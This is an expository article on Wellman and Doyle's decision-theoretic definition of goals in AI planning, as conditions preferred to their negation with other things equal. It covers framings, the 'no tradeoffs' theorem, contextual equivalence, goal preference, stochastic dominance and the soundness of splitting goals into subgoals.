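# Wellman and Doyle's Preferential Semantics for Goals

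## Why a list of goals is not enough to choose a plan

Preferential semantics for goals is a theory of what it means for an agent, whether a person or a program, to have a goal. It comes from AI planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to work out a course of action in advance. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) define a goal as a condition the agent prefers to its opposite, other things being equal. They used decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, because they thought a list of goals alone was not enough for deciding what to do.

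Michael Wellman was then at the AI office of Wright Laboratory, on Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, and Jon Doyle was at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Wellman had completed his doctorate at MIT three years earlier, in 1988, with a thesis on a closely related problem, *Formulation of tradeoffs in planning under uncertainty*.

### How planning programs used goals

Most planners of the period descended from STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. Haddawy and Rendell (1990) describe its method in *Planning and decision theory*. The user supplies a starting situation, a goal (a list of facts that must hold at the end) and a set of actions. Each action is specified by its preconditions and the facts it makes true or false. The program works backward from the goal. It picks an action that produces one of the goal facts, adds that action's preconditions to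 the list of facts still to achieve, and repeats until all the remaining facts hold in the starting situation.

A standard planning exercise featured a hungry monkey in a room with a movable box and bananas hanging out of reach. Given the goal "the monkey is fed", a planner returns four steps: walk to the box, push it under the bananas, climb it, and eat. The planner accepts any plan that ends with the monkey fed and rejects all others, a test Haddawy and Rendell call "a simple binary criterion".

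Wellman and Doyle saw two problems with choosing a plan from goals alone. If the room holds four boxes, four plans may feed the monkey, and the goal gives no reason to prefer the nearby box to the one in the far corner. If no plan can succeed, the goal gives no guidance. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, illustrate the second problem with someone who asks for three books from the library and would still like two of them if the third is out, although a yes/no test scores two books the same as none.

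Researchers knew that a yes/no goal test left something out. Swartout's *DARPA Santa Cruz Workshop on Planning*, a report on a meeting of the US defense research agency, describes a panel on what planners might borrow from probability and decision analysis, since doctors and soldiers have to plan even though they rarely know the exact state of the world. Many programmers had already added numerical scores to the goal test. Wellman and Doyle complained that nobody had said what these scores meant, so nobody could check whether they were any good. Even so, the yes/no test remained common. Haddawy and Hanks found it in 55 of the 67 papers on planning algorithms they reviewed from conferences held in 1992, 1994 and 1996.

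### Outcomes, preferences and utilities

Decision theory starts from the agent's preferences among outcomes. An *outcome* describes everything the agent cares about in the result of a plan, and Ω is the set of all outcomes. A *proposition* is the set of outcomes in which some condition holds. For example, "the monkey has bananas" is the set of all outcomes in which the monkey has bananas, however much they differ in other ways. The agent's *preference order* ranks the outcomes, and ω ≽ ω′ means that ω is at least as good as ω′. The order is complete (it covers every pair of outcomes) and transitive, and it allows ties. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that better outcomes get higher numbers.

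When a plan could have several outcomes, decision theorists evaluate it by its *expected utility*, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. These utilities have to reflect the agent's attitude to risk as well as its ranking of outcomes, whereas Wellman and Doyle's definition of a goal needs only the ranking.

The monkey can serve as an example again. Feldman, in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, a 1977 article with R. F. Sproull, gave eating a utility of 200, subtracted a cost for every step, and allowed for cardboard boxes that collapse under the monkey. Suppose that the near box holds with probability 0.8 and takes 30 units of effort, while the far box holds with probability 0.9 and takes 60. Suppose too that the monkey spends the effort either way and that going hungry counts as zero. Then:

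- near box: 0.8 × 170 + 0.2 × (−30) = 130
- far box: 0.9 × 140 + 0.1 × (−60) = 120

A planner that maximizes the chance of reaching the goal picks the far box. A planner that maximizes expected utility picks the near one.

### Simpler readings of a goal

The most direct way to connect goals to preferences does without "other things being equal" and supposes that there are only two outcomes, success and failure, and that the agent prefers success. Haddawy and Hanks showed in 1990 that this is a strong assumption, because maximizing the probability of the goal always agrees with maximizing expected utility only if utility takes just two values, one for every success and a lower one for every failure.

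The monkey's preferences don't fit this two-outcome reading. Wellman and Doyle point out that outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how many there are, how good they are, whether it slips on a peel, and even whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse than many without. A planner that considers only bananas will often choose badly, and an analyst who assumes the monkey wants nothing else will see nothing wrong with the choice. Even in chess, which seems to fit better, a player may care about draws or about how much one game matters within a match. The two-outcome reading also covers only one goal at a time, and most of the hard questions in planning concern several.

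A second attempt keeps the full set of outcomes and ranks every outcome that satisfies the goal at least as high as every outcome that does not. The lottery example counts against this, because a hungry monkey with a winning ticket may be better off than a fed monkey without one. In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) proved a more damaging result that they called the "no tradeoffs" theorem.

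Suppose two goals, p and q, can hold or fail separately. Let *a* be any outcome with p but not q, and *b* any outcome with q but not p. Then *a* ≽ *b* because p is a goal, and *b* ≽ *a* because q is a goal, so the two outcomes tie, whatever else is true of them.

Adding more goals makes the problem worse. With a third goal, r, compare an outcome *x* that achieves p and q but not r with an outcome *y* that achieves p alone. Then *x* ≽ *y*, because *x* has q and *y* lacks it. But for any outcome *z* that has r and lacks p, the goal p gives *y* ≽ *z* and the goal r gives *z* ≽ *x*. It follows that *y* ≽ *x*, so *x* and *y* tie as well. In general, for any number of goals of which each pair is logically independent, this reading leaves only three levels: total success, partial success and total failure. An outcome that achieves nine goals out of ten therefore ranks no higher than one that achieves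 a single goal.

*Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) illustrates the result with jobs. If someone states that high pay is better than low pay and that short hours are better than long ones, then on this reading a well-paid job with long hours is exactly as good as a badly paid job with short hours. If they prefer the well-paid job, they cannot add that preference later, because it contradicts what the two goals already imply. This is a serious defect for people who want to describe their preferences a piece at a time.

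A third approach gives each goal a fixed bonus in utility and adds up the bonuses, so partial successes can differ in utility. Robert Wilensky had proposed adding up goal values, and Haddawy and Rendell objected that the value of one goal often depends on whether the agent attains another. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of a truck that must be fueled and loaded by seven in the morning. Fuel or cargo alone is worth little, but the two together are worth a lot, and no pair of fixed bonuses can reproduce that. Wellman and Doyle grant that bonuses are consistent with their own definition, but object that they impose far more regularity on the agent's preferences than people ordinarily intend when they state a goal. For example, someone who wants bananas and also wants to avoid a fall has not thereby decided how much one matters relative to the other.

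In 1990, Haddawy and Hanks proposed letting successes differ in utility from one another, and failures too, but only within bounds. Suppose every outcome with bananas has a utility between 80 and 100, and every outcome without them a utility between 0 and 20. A plan that obtains bananas with probability α then has an expected utility of at least 80α. A rival plan with probability β has at most 100β + 20(1 − β), which is 20 + 80β. The first plan must be better whenever α exceeds β by more than 0.25, and the planner can establish this without assigning an exact utility to every outcome. In their 1998 article, Haddawy and Hanks derive similar thresholds for goals with deadlines, so that a planner can discard an inferior plan before finishing it.

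Wellman and Doyle replied that once an agent has several goals or competing objectives, variation in other features of the outcome can make any fixed bounds on the values of success and failure overlap. For example, if the monkey may win a lottery prize worth 500 with or without bananas, the value of success ranges from 80 to 600 and the value of failure from 0 to 520. Even a plan that is certain to obtain bananas then has no guaranteed advantage over a plan that is certain not to. Comparing outcomes with other things equal avoids this problem because it holds the lottery result fixed.

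Haddawy and Hanks argue that an arbitrary utility function doesn't indicate how to repair or improve a plan. At worst, the planner must build two complete plans, generate every outcome of each, discard the worse one and start again. A goal, by contrast, shows the planner what is still missing. Their 1998 model therefore keeps goals but lets an agent meet them partly or late, and weighs them against fuel, time and money. They also report some evidence that this helps. On 13 cargo-delivery problems, search rules written for ordinary yes/no goals also sped up the search for the best plan, generally by more than they had sped up the original task. With late deadlines, however, finding the best plan was consistently harder than finding one that worked.

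The 1998 model seems to answer part of Wellman and Doyle's objection, since resources get their own utility function instead of widening the bands. But it requires much more than a list of goals. Somebody has to supply numerical weights and defend the assumption that the agent's attitude to gambles on one goal does not depend on its success with the others. Conditions that interact, like the fuel and the cargo, have to be combined into a single goal.

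### Desire, commitment and the case for keeping goals

Planners use goals for two purposes that are easy to confuse. A goal marks a state as desirable, and adopting it also commits the agent, to some degree, to pursuing that state. The monkey may want both bananas and a nap but commit only to getting the bananas. Wellman and Doyle analyze only desire and refer readers to Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 work for an analysis of intention. Their definition therefore does not determine which desires an agent should act on, or when it should give one up.

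Wellman and Doyle still wanted planners to use goals. They regarded preference over the results of plans as fundamental, and goals as a "computationally useful heuristic approximation" to it. They thought working directly with a full utility function would take a lot of computation, at least in straightforward implementations. Committing to a goal reduces that computation, because a planner that takes "has bananas" as settled can ignore all outcomes without bananas, and its utility function has one fewer dimension to cover. The goal also organizes the search. When a goal expresses a desire, it gives the planner a test for when to stop that it can apply to one plan without comparing that plan with every alternative. Haddawy and Hanks add that people can communicate goals more easily than utility functions, and that a goal sets a time horizon beyond which the planner need not look.

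Wellman and Doyle share Herbert Simon's concern with limited computation but deal with it differently. Simon argued in 1955 that decision theory describes real choosers badly and, as a standard for them, neglects the process of deciding. In his theory of *satisficing*, or settling on an option that is good enough, a goal is an aspiration level, a threshold above which the agent counts a result as satisfactory. Wellman and Doyle accept utility theory as the account of what an agent's objectives mean, and consider computational limits only when designing the decision procedure. Simon gave examples of how an agent might set its thresholds when it already has a more precise description of its preferences. Wellman and Doyle state conditions that any such step from preferences to goals must satisfy, and they also address the inverse problem of working out what preferences follow from known goals.

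## A goal as a condition preferred to its opposite, other things being equal

Suppose a monkey prefers having bananas to not having them, other things being equal. To make this precise, Wellman and Doyle had to specify what the other things are and when two outcomes agree on them. A set of outcomes alone does not contain that information, so they gave each outcome coordinates, as analytic geometry does with points. One coordinate can then vary while the rest stay fixed.

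### Framings and the definition of a goal

A *framing* describes each outcome as a list of attribute values, and no two outcomes share a list. Formally, it is a one-to-one map φ from Ω into a product A₁ × … × Aₙ, where Aᵢ is the set of values that attribute i can take. Some attributes have two values, such as whether the monkey has bananas. Others have many, such as how many bananas it has, and a target ("exactly four bananas") or a threshold ("at least four") turns these into propositions.

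A framing is *exact* if every combination of attribute values is a possible outcome. "Has bananas" and "won the lottery" give an exact framing of four outcomes, since either can be true without the other. "Has bananas" and "has fruit" do not give an exact framing, because no outcome has bananas without fruit.

To test whether a condition γ is a goal, Wellman and Doyle make γ one of the attributes and group all the others into a *residual*, written β. Each outcome ω then consists of γ or ¬γ (not γ) together with a residual ω_β. Their definition reads:

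- γ is a *goal* in the framing φ if, for every outcome ω, (γ, ω_β) ≽ (¬γ, ω_β) whenever both combinations are possible outcomes.
- γ is a *strict goal* in φ if γ is a goal in φ and ¬γ is not.

For γ to be a goal, any outcome with γ must be at least as good as the outcome that lacks γ but matches it in every other attribute, if such an outcome exists. For γ to be a strict goal, the outcome with γ must also be better in at least one such pair.

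A condition can still be a goal if some residuals make it irrelevant, but not if any residual reverses the preference. For example, "has bananas" can be a goal even though a monkey that is already full may not care about bananas. But if bananas make a monkey with a stomach ache worse off, "has bananas" is not a goal, however much the monkey enjoys them at other times.

The definition avoids the "no tradeoffs" result because it compares only outcomes that differ in a single attribute. If p and q are both goals, an outcome with only p and an outcome with only q differ in two attributes, so neither goal ranks them and the agent can prefer either.

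Achieving a goal does not always raise expected utility, because the steps toward it may change other attributes. Suppose bananas are worth 10 to the monkey with everything else fixed, and climbing for them brings a 20% chance of a fall that costs 60. The expected loss from falling is 12, so the climb lowers expected utility by 2 even though "has bananas" is a goal.

### The raincoat example

Wellman and Doyle's main example concerns someone who would rather stay out of the rain, wants a raincoat when out in it, and finds the coat a nuisance otherwise. Let p be "I am wearing a raincoat" and q "I am out in the rain". The following utilities fit these preferences, and only their order matters:

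| | With coat | Without coat |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the rain | 2 | 3 |
| In the rain | 1 | 0 |

The attributes p and q give an exact framing, and in it the definition gives the answers most people would expect. Staying out of the rain is a goal, because it raises utility from 1 to 2 with a coat and from 0 to 3 without one. Neither wearing a coat nor going without one is a goal, because wearing a coat raises utility from 0 to 1 in the rain but lowers it from 3 to 2 out of the rain.

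We can also describe the same four outcomes with three attributes: p, p∧¬q ("I am wearing a coat and am out of the rain") and ¬p∧¬q ("I am not wearing a coat and am out of the rain").

| Outcome | Utility | p | p∧¬q | ¬p∧¬q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coat, out of the rain | 3 | false | false | true |
| Coat, out of the rain | 2 | true | true | false |
| Coat, in the rain | 1 | true | false | false |
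| No coat, in the rain | 0 | false | false | false |

Testing p means comparing outcomes that agree in the last two columns, and only the bottom two rows do. Both involve rain, and the one with the coat is better, so wearing a coat is now a strict goal. The two outcomes out of the rain counted against the coat before, but the definition now ignores them because their residuals no longer match.

The mirror-image framing uses the attributes p, p∧q and ¬p∧q. The only outcomes that agree in the last two attributes are the two out of the rain, which have utilities 3 and 2, so going without a coat becomes a strict goal.

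Banning superfluous attributes would not prevent this. Wellman and Doyle call a framing *redundant* if one attribute's value follows completely from the values of the others, as happens when the list repeats p under another name. Neither raincoat framing is redundant in this sense, since each of the three attributes can vary in at least one case while the other two stay fixed.

### How far goals depend on the framing

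Wellman and Doyle state two propositions about this dependence. They say a framing φ *subsumes* a framing φ′ if any outcomes that share a residual in φ′ also share one in φ, so φ includes every comparison in φ′ and perhaps others. For instance, the exact raincoat framing includes two comparisons for testing p, and each of the three-attribute framings keeps one of them.

Proposition 1 states that if φ subsumes φ′, then every goal in φ is also a goal in φ′, and if γ is a strict goal in φ′, then ¬γ is not a goal in φ. The proof relies on every comparison in φ′ also being in φ. A goal that holds for all the comparisons in φ therefore holds for those in φ′, and a pair of outcomes in φ′ where the γ outcome is strictly preferred is also in φ, where it rules out ¬γ as a goal.

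Wellman and Doyle add that an exact framing subsumes all others, and conclude that a goal in an exact framing is a goal in every framing. This is too strong, because two exact framings can pair the outcomes differently. Suppose the monkey's utilities are 11 for bananas and a lottery win, 10 for the win alone, 1 for bananas alone and 0 for neither. With the attributes "bananas" and "lottery", having bananas is a goal, because the monkey prefers having them whether it wins the lottery (11 over 10) or not (1 over 0). Now replace "lottery" with "match", which is true when the monkey has both or neither. This framing is also exact, because each combination of "bananas" and "match" picks out exactly one outcome. But when "match" is false, the monkey has either bananas alone (1) or the lottery win alone (10), so having bananas is no longer a goal.

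Proposition 1 still holds, but it guarantees that a goal remains a goal only in framings that add no new comparisons. For a condition to be a goal in every framing, every outcome that satisfies it must be at least as good as every outcome that does not, because for any such pair someone can construct a framing in which the two share a residual. This is the reading that led to the "no tradeoffs" theorem. Most ordinary goals would not meet this standard, though staying out of the rain does in the raincoat example, since 3 and 2 both exceed 1 and 0.

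Proposition 2 concerns conditions like wearing a raincoat. Suppose neither γ nor ¬γ is a strict goal in an exact framing. Then either γ makes no difference to preference in any framing, or γ is a strict goal in one nonredundant framing and ¬γ is a strict goal in another.

One objection is that the definition depends on an arbitrary choice of attributes. Wellman and Doyle wanted a standard for checking whether planning programs act rationally, but a designer who can choose the attributes can determine whether a raincoat counts as a goal.

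Part of this objection has an answer. The agent ranks the four outcomes the same way in every framing, and the framings differ only in which pairs of outcomes they compare. In effect, the framing that favors the coat tests whether a coat is better given rain, and it is, but the phrase "other things being equal" conceals that condition. The lottery example is harder to answer this way, because both framings are exact and nothing in the preference order marks "lottery" as a more natural attribute than "match". Whoever describes the outcomes has to make that judgment.

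### Three repairs

Wellman and Doyle suggest three ways to deal with a condition that is a goal only in some framings, but they develop none of them in detail.

One solution is to write the qualification into the goal. The goal "I am wearing a raincoat" becomes ¬q∨p, "I am not out in the rain without a raincoat". In a framing with the attributes ¬q∨p, ¬p∨q and q, the only remaining test of this goal compares the two outcomes in the rain, and the goal passes. The other half of the person's attitude to coats, ¬p∨q or "I am not wearing a raincoat out of the rain", is also a goal, because it passes its only test, which compares the two outcomes out of the rain, 3 with 2.

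This works, but the framing is no longer exact, since only four of the eight combinations of values are possible. The first goal holds under every framing because it excludes only the worst outcome. The second excludes the outcome worth 2, and it fails under a framing that matches this outcome with one in the rain. Whoever writes the goal also has to think of every exception in advance, including cold days when a coat is welcome without rain.

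Another repair is to look for a more fundamental goal, an idea Wellman and Doyle take from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. People want raincoats in the rain because they want to be dry, so the goal becomes "I am dry". This explains the preference and also covers umbrellas and shelters. In the small example, though, if the coat always works, the person is dry in exactly the outcomes where they are not out in the rain without a coat. A proposition is a set of outcomes, so "I am dry" and the qualified goal are the same proposition. They differ only when the outcomes record more detail, such as whether the coat leaks. Explaining the dislike of coats in good weather still requires a second fundamental goal, perhaps comfort.

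The remaining repair is to make the goal conditional by considering only the outcomes in which it rains. Among those outcomes, wearing a coat is a goal in an exact framing. Doyle and colleagues write this as p ≥_q ¬p, meaning "p over not-p, given q". They also prove that a goal remains a goal when its condition is tightened. If wearing a coat is a goal given rain, it is also a goal given cold rain, because the tighter condition only removes comparisons that must hold. However, a strict goal may stop being strict if the tighter condition removes the outcomes in which it made a difference.

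The conditional form seems the best of the three for recording what a person means, because the condition appears in the goal itself, where others can question it. But the choice of condition can still determine whether p or ¬p is a goal. Doyle and colleagues prove that if neither is a goal without restrictions, then some condition makes p a strict goal and another makes ¬p one. They interpret such conditions as limits on what the agent knows to be possible, or on what its construction allows. On that interpretation, an agent that learns it will be out in the rain acquires the goal of wearing a coat without any change in its preferences.

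### Preferential independence and von Wright's logic

Decision analysts already had a similar concept. In multiattribute utility theory, which builds utility functions out of separate attributes, an attribute is *preferentially independent* of the others if the agent ranks its values the same way whatever values the others take. In the raincoat example, rain is preferentially independent of the coat, but not the reverse. The usual definition is slightly more demanding than Wellman and Doyle's definition of a goal, because a strict preference must stay strict in every case, whereas the agent may be indifferent to a goal in some cases.

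*Utility independence* requires that the agent's preferences among gambles on one attribute not depend on the other attributes. It is generally stronger than preferential independence, but Doyle and Wellman point out that the two coincide for a single two-valued attribute. The agent ranks gambles on such an attribute by the probability of the better value, so the only requirement is that the same value is always better. A higher chance of achieving a goal therefore never lowers expected utility if the residual is fixed. The monkey's climb lowered expected utility only because it also changed the risk of a fall.

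Philosophers had studied preference with other things equal well before 1991. G. H. von Wright made it central to his 1963 book *The Logic of Preference*, which gives rules for deciding whether statements about preferences are logically true. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) illustrates his main idea with someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella. That person may still prefer an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without them. To exclude such comparisons, von Wright used a rule called *amplification*. Under this rule, preferring p to q means preferring p to q when a further condition r is true in both cases, and also when r is false in both cases. The rule applies to every basic sentence r that the preference statement does not mention.

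Von Wright's rule also depends on how people describe the world, because it holds fixed whichever sentences the language contains and the statement leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) notes a symptom of this: amplification does not always stay valid when a basic sentence in it is replaced with another sentence, as logical laws normally do. For example, putting p in place of r produces a comparison involving "p and not p", which can never be true. Doyle and Wellman credit von Wright with a definition very similar to the one in their 1991 logic with Shoham, but say he did not recognize this difficulty.

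Defining a goal by comparison with its opposite has an even closer precedent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A. P. Brogan defined "good" in 1919 as "better than its negation". In *The logic of preference reconsidered*, von Wright (1972) considered the same definition with other things held equal and found that it conflicted with several deep-rooted intuitions about value. He thought a better definition would compare each state with one that has no value.

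That criticism matters less for goals than for goodness. If a fire is certain to destroy at least one house, "the fire stops after one house" is preferable to its opposite, though few people would call it good. It is still a sensible goal for a firefighter, who has to choose among the outcomes still possible.

### Contextual equivalence

In their 1994 paper, Doyle and Wellman treated being "otherwise the same" as a basic relation between outcomes, instead of using attributes to determine it as they had before. For each set of propositions being compared, a *contextual equivalence* sorts all outcomes into groups whose members count as the same apart from those propositions. A condition p is a goal if, within each group, every outcome with p is at least as good as every outcome without it.

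The raincoat example shows how much depends on the sorting. With the four outcomes identified by their utilities, wearing a coat fares as follows:

- Groups {3, 2} and {1, 0}, which hold the weather fixed: neither wearing a coat nor going without one is a goal.
- Group {1, 0}, with the other outcomes on their own: wearing a coat is a strict goal.
- Group {3, 2}, with the other outcomes on their own: going without a coat is a strict goal.
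- All four outcomes in one group: neither is a goal, and the test has become the all-against-all comparison behind the "no tradeoffs" theorem.
- Every outcome on its own: there is nothing to compare, so every condition is trivially a goal and none is strict.

Matching outcomes by attributes becomes a special case, in which two outcomes are grouped together if they agree on every attribute except the one being tested. The general version is more flexible because the grouping can change with the question. Someone judging raincoats can sensibly hold the weather fixed. But a person who always dresses for the weather may want to judge it by comparing being in the rain with a coat (1) to being out of the rain without one (3). These outcomes differ in both of the original attributes, p and q, so matching them requires the more general contextual equivalence.

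This solves a technical problem, since the theory no longer requires outcomes to have coordinates, but the definition still depends on an arbitrary choice, now of a sorting instead of attributes. Doyle and Wellman describe kinds of contextual equivalence that support useful rules of inference, but their basic definition allows any sorting, including the last two in the list, and the agent's preferences do not determine which one is right. Even after someone has chosen a sorting, restricting the set of possible outcomes can turn a condition that is not a goal into one. The choice of sorting is now explicit, though, so two people who disagree about a goal can check whether they disagree about preferences or about what counts as equal.

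Van Benthem and colleagues give each preference statement a list of the sentences to hold equal, and compare two outcomes only if they agree on every sentence in the list. Lengthening the list can only remove comparisons, so it never destroys a goal, though shortening it may. They give a complete set of inference rules for finite lists, but holding everything else equal may well require an infinite list. In 2025 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still described finding a complete set of rules for arbitrary infinite lists as an open problem.

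Requiring exact equality may also be too strict. In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* (2001), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of choosing a living-room table. When he says that a round table is better than a square one, he means better than any square table that does not differ significantly in height, wood, finish or price. A contextual equivalence cannot always express this, because equivalence is transitive. If a $10 difference in price is insignificant, then a $500 table is equivalent to a $510 table, which is equivalent to a $520 table, and so on, which would make the $500 table equivalent to one that costs $5,000.

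Hansson's earlier article, *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996), avoids this with a more general device, a function that directly selects the pairs of alternatives relevant to a comparison. He suggests basing the selection on similarity, which need not be transitive. The person choosing the table still has to decide which differences are significant.

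## What a set of goals implies, and which ways of splitting goals are sound

Wellman and Doyle use an agent's preferences to define which conditions count as goals. A planner usually has to infer preferences from goals, because its user lists the goals and leaves the preferences unstated. Wellman and Doyle therefore asked which preferences follow from a list of goals, and whether the parts of a goal are goals too.

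### What follows from the goals alone

Take a framing with one attribute for each goal and a residual that covers everything else the agent cares about. Wellman and Doyle define *goal preference* as follows:

- An outcome ω is *goal-preferred* to ω′ if the two have the same residual and ω satisfies every goal that ω′ satisfies.

Suppose the monkey wants to be fed, rested and dry, and hold everything else fixed. The three goals give 8 outcomes and 28 pairs of outcomes. Goal preference ranks 19 of the pairs and leaves 9 open:

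- three pairs with one goal against another, such as fed only against rested only
- three pairs with two goals against a different two, such as fed and rested against rested and dry
- three pairs with one goal against the other two, such as fed only against rested and dry

So an outcome does not rank above another just because it achieves more goals. An outcome that achieves two goals ranks above an outcome that achieves one only if that one is among the two.

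The share of outcome pairs that goal preference ranks shrinks quickly as goals are added. In a ranked pair, each goal holds in both outcomes, in neither, or only in the better one. With m goals, there are 3ᵐ such combinations, but 2ᵐ of them pair an outcome with itself, so goal preference ranks 3ᵐ − 2ᵐ pairs. For ten goals, this is 58,025 of 523,776 pairs, or about 11%. These counts assume a single fixed residual. If the monkey may also win or lose a lottery unrelated to any goal, the three-goal example has 120 pairs, and goal preference ranks only 38.

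Wellman and Doyle's Proposition 3 shows that, in an exact framing, ω is goal-preferred to ω′ if and only if ω is at least as good as ω′ in every preference order that makes all the listed conditions goals. The goals therefore imply no comparisons beyond those given by goal-preference.

One half of the proof starts at ω′ and adds, one at a time, the goals that only ω satisfies. Each step changes a single attribute, so by the definition of a goal the result is at least as good as before, and by transitivity ω is at least as good as ω′. The other half shows that if goal preference does not rank ω at least as high as ω′, some preference order respects the goals but puts ω′ first. If ω′ is dry and ω is not, being dry can be worth 100 and every other goal 1. If the residuals differ, the residual of ω′ can be worth 100 more than that of ω.

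Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, use the same test for their graphical language for preferences that hold other things equal: a conclusion follows only if it is true in every ranking that fits the user's statements. They also note that the gaps matter only when the agent cannot have the preferred value of every attribute, because separate preferences do not determine which compromise to accept.

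The switching argument also needs the intermediate outcomes to exist, which is why the framing must be exact. Doyle and Wellman illustrate this with people who are tall, medium or short and thin, trim or fat, where taller is better and thinner is better. Suppose that everyone short is fat and everyone fat is short. The intuitive conclusion that a tall, trim person ranks above a short, fat one then doesn't follow, because there is no short, trim person or tall, fat person to provide the middle step. Adding a fictitious short, trim person restores the inference.

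### From outcomes to plans

When the results of plans are certain, each plan leads to one outcome, so the ranking of outcomes also ranks the plans. One plan is goal-preferred to another if it achieves every goal the other achieves and produces the same residual.

This ranks few of the choices a planner faces. The goals do not rank a plan that feeds the monkey against one that lets it rest. They also do not rank two plans that both feed the monkey if only one breaks the box and no goal mentions the box. They do not even rank a plan that achieves every listed goal above one that achieves none, if only one of the two breaks the box. The planner can't dismiss the box as irrelevant, since outcomes record only what the agent cares about. Adding "the box is intact" to the goals settles the choice between two plans that both feed the monkey, but it does not settle whether feeding the monkey is worth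 breaking the box.

Under uncertainty, a plan gives a probability distribution over outcomes, and the probability of each goal is not enough to rank plans. An example from Bacchus and Grove's *Graphical models for preference and utility* (2013) shows why. An agent assigns utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither, so health and wealth are both goals. One gamble gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4. Another gives a probability of 1/2 to having both and 1/2 to having neither. Both gambles offer a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, but the first has an expected utility of 2 and the second 2.5.

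One plan can even be more likely than another to achieve each goal and still be worse. With the same utilities, a coin flip between health alone and wealth alone gives each goal a 50% probability and has an expected utility of 1.5. A plan with a 40% chance of achieving both goals and a 60% chance of achieving neither has an expected utility of 2.

Wellman and Doyle point instead to *stochastic dominance*. When outcomes form a single scale from worst to best, plan A dominates plan B if, for every outcome, A is no more likely than B to yield that outcome or a worse one. Range and Østerdal (2019), in *First-order Dominance*, give three equivalent tests for outcomes with several attributes. A dominates B if:

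- moving probability only from better outcomes to worse ones can turn A's distribution into B's
- A gives no more probability than B to any set of outcomes that includes everything worse than its members
- A has at least as much expected utility as B for every utility function that never falls when an attribute improves

The last test connects to goals because, with the residual fixed, a utility function makes every listed condition a goal exactly when it never falls as the agent achieves another goal. Dominance therefore does for uncertain plans what Proposition 3 does for outcomes. Neither of Bacchus and Grove's gambles dominates the other, because the all-or-nothing gamble is more likely to yield both goods but also more likely to yield neither. If health alone and wealth alone were each worth 4, the order would reverse, with an expected utility of 3.25 for the even spread and 2.5 for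 all-or-nothing.

Goal preference never ranks outcomes with different residuals, so when residuals can vary, two plans are comparable only if they give every residual the same total probability. Comparable plans can differ only in how they distribute that probability among outcomes with the same residual.

Wellman (2013) showed in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* that partial rankings can still eliminate bad plans, using a medical problem without numbers. A patient may have a disease. Treatment makes a cure more likely but can have side effects, and a test gives some evidence of the disease but carries a risk. Combining the choices about testing and treatment gives eight strategies, some of them nonsensical. For example, testing and then withholding treatment whatever the result is worse than doing nothing, because it adds only the risk of the test.

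Treating only patients who test negative can be ruled out, although no single alternative dominates it. Wellman compares it with skipping the test and treating at random, with a probability equal to the chance that a sick patient tests negative. The random strategy treats sick patients just as often, treats healthy ones no more often, and avoids the test. A random mixture is never better than both of its components, so either always treating or never treating is at least as good as treating only after a negative test. Numbers are needed to choose among the three remaining strategies: doing nothing, treating without testing, and treating only after a positive test.

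The monkey's climb for bananas lowered expected utility because it risked a fall. An action that achieves one goal can also lower expected utility by making another goal less likely. Suppose a job is certain to make someone wealthy but cuts their chance of staying healthy from 90% to 10%, and that they would not be wealthy without it. With Bacchus and Grove's utilities, their expected utility is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 without the job and 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 with it.

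### Breaking a goal into parts

Planners routinely break a compound goal into *subgoals*. In AND/OR search, a planner given the goal "p and q" works on both p and q, and one given "p or q" works on either. If the parts are not themselves goals, a planner that treats them as goals may act against the agent's preferences.

Wellman and Doyle's Proposition 4 concerns the opposite step, from a part to a compound. Suppose p is a goal in a framing with the attributes p, q and a residual β. Then:

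- "p and q" is a goal in the framing with the attributes p∧q, ¬p∧¬q, q and β.
- "p or q" is a goal in the framing with the attributes p∨q, ¬p∨¬q, q and β.

The claim about "p and q" is easy to check by listing the four cases for a fixed β:

| Outcome | p∧q | ¬p∧¬q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | true | false | true |
| p only | false | false | false |
| q only | false | false | true |
| Neither | false | true | false |

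To test p∧q, we need outcomes that agree in the last two columns but differ in the column for p∧q. Only "both" and "q only" qualify. In each, q is true, but p is true only in "both", which is at least as good because p is a goal.

This result is weaker than it sounds, since q need not be a goal. For example, if "fed" is a goal, then "fed and has a broken leg" is also a goal in the corresponding framing. That framing removes comparisons with a healthy leg, so the only test is whether being fed with a broken leg is preferred to being hungry with a broken leg.

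The converses of both claims are false. Doyle and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent ranks "p and q" first, "neither" second, "p only" third and "q only" last. The conjunction is a goal because it beats every alternative. But neither p nor q is a goal by itself, because achieving only one of them is worse than achieving neither.

Preferences like these are common. Let p be "I have a nonrefundable flight" and q be "I have a nonrefundable hotel room". A traveler may rank having both first, then having neither, then having a flight but nowhere to stay, and last having a room they cannot reach. A planner that treats the flight as a goal in its own right may book it, find every hotel full, and leave the traveler worse off than if it had done nothing.

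Splitting an "or" goal into its parts can also be unsound. Someone who wants dinner at one of two restaurants may prefer one dinner to two and two to none. "Dinner at the first or the second" is then a goal, but neither dinner is a goal by itself, because each makes things worse once the person has had the other. A planner can safely pick one restaurant and stop, but if it pursues both dinners as separate goals, it will arrange two when the person would have preferred one.

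How much harm this causes depends on when the planner acts. If it finds a complete plan before booking anything, and its actions always work, it never ends up with only the flight. The risk comes from acting on one subgoal before knowing the rest will succeed. Suppose the traveler's utilities are 10 for both a flight and a room, 0 for neither and −3 for the flight alone. Booking the flight first raises expected utility only if the chance of then finding a room exceeds 3/13, or about 23%.

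### Combining goals

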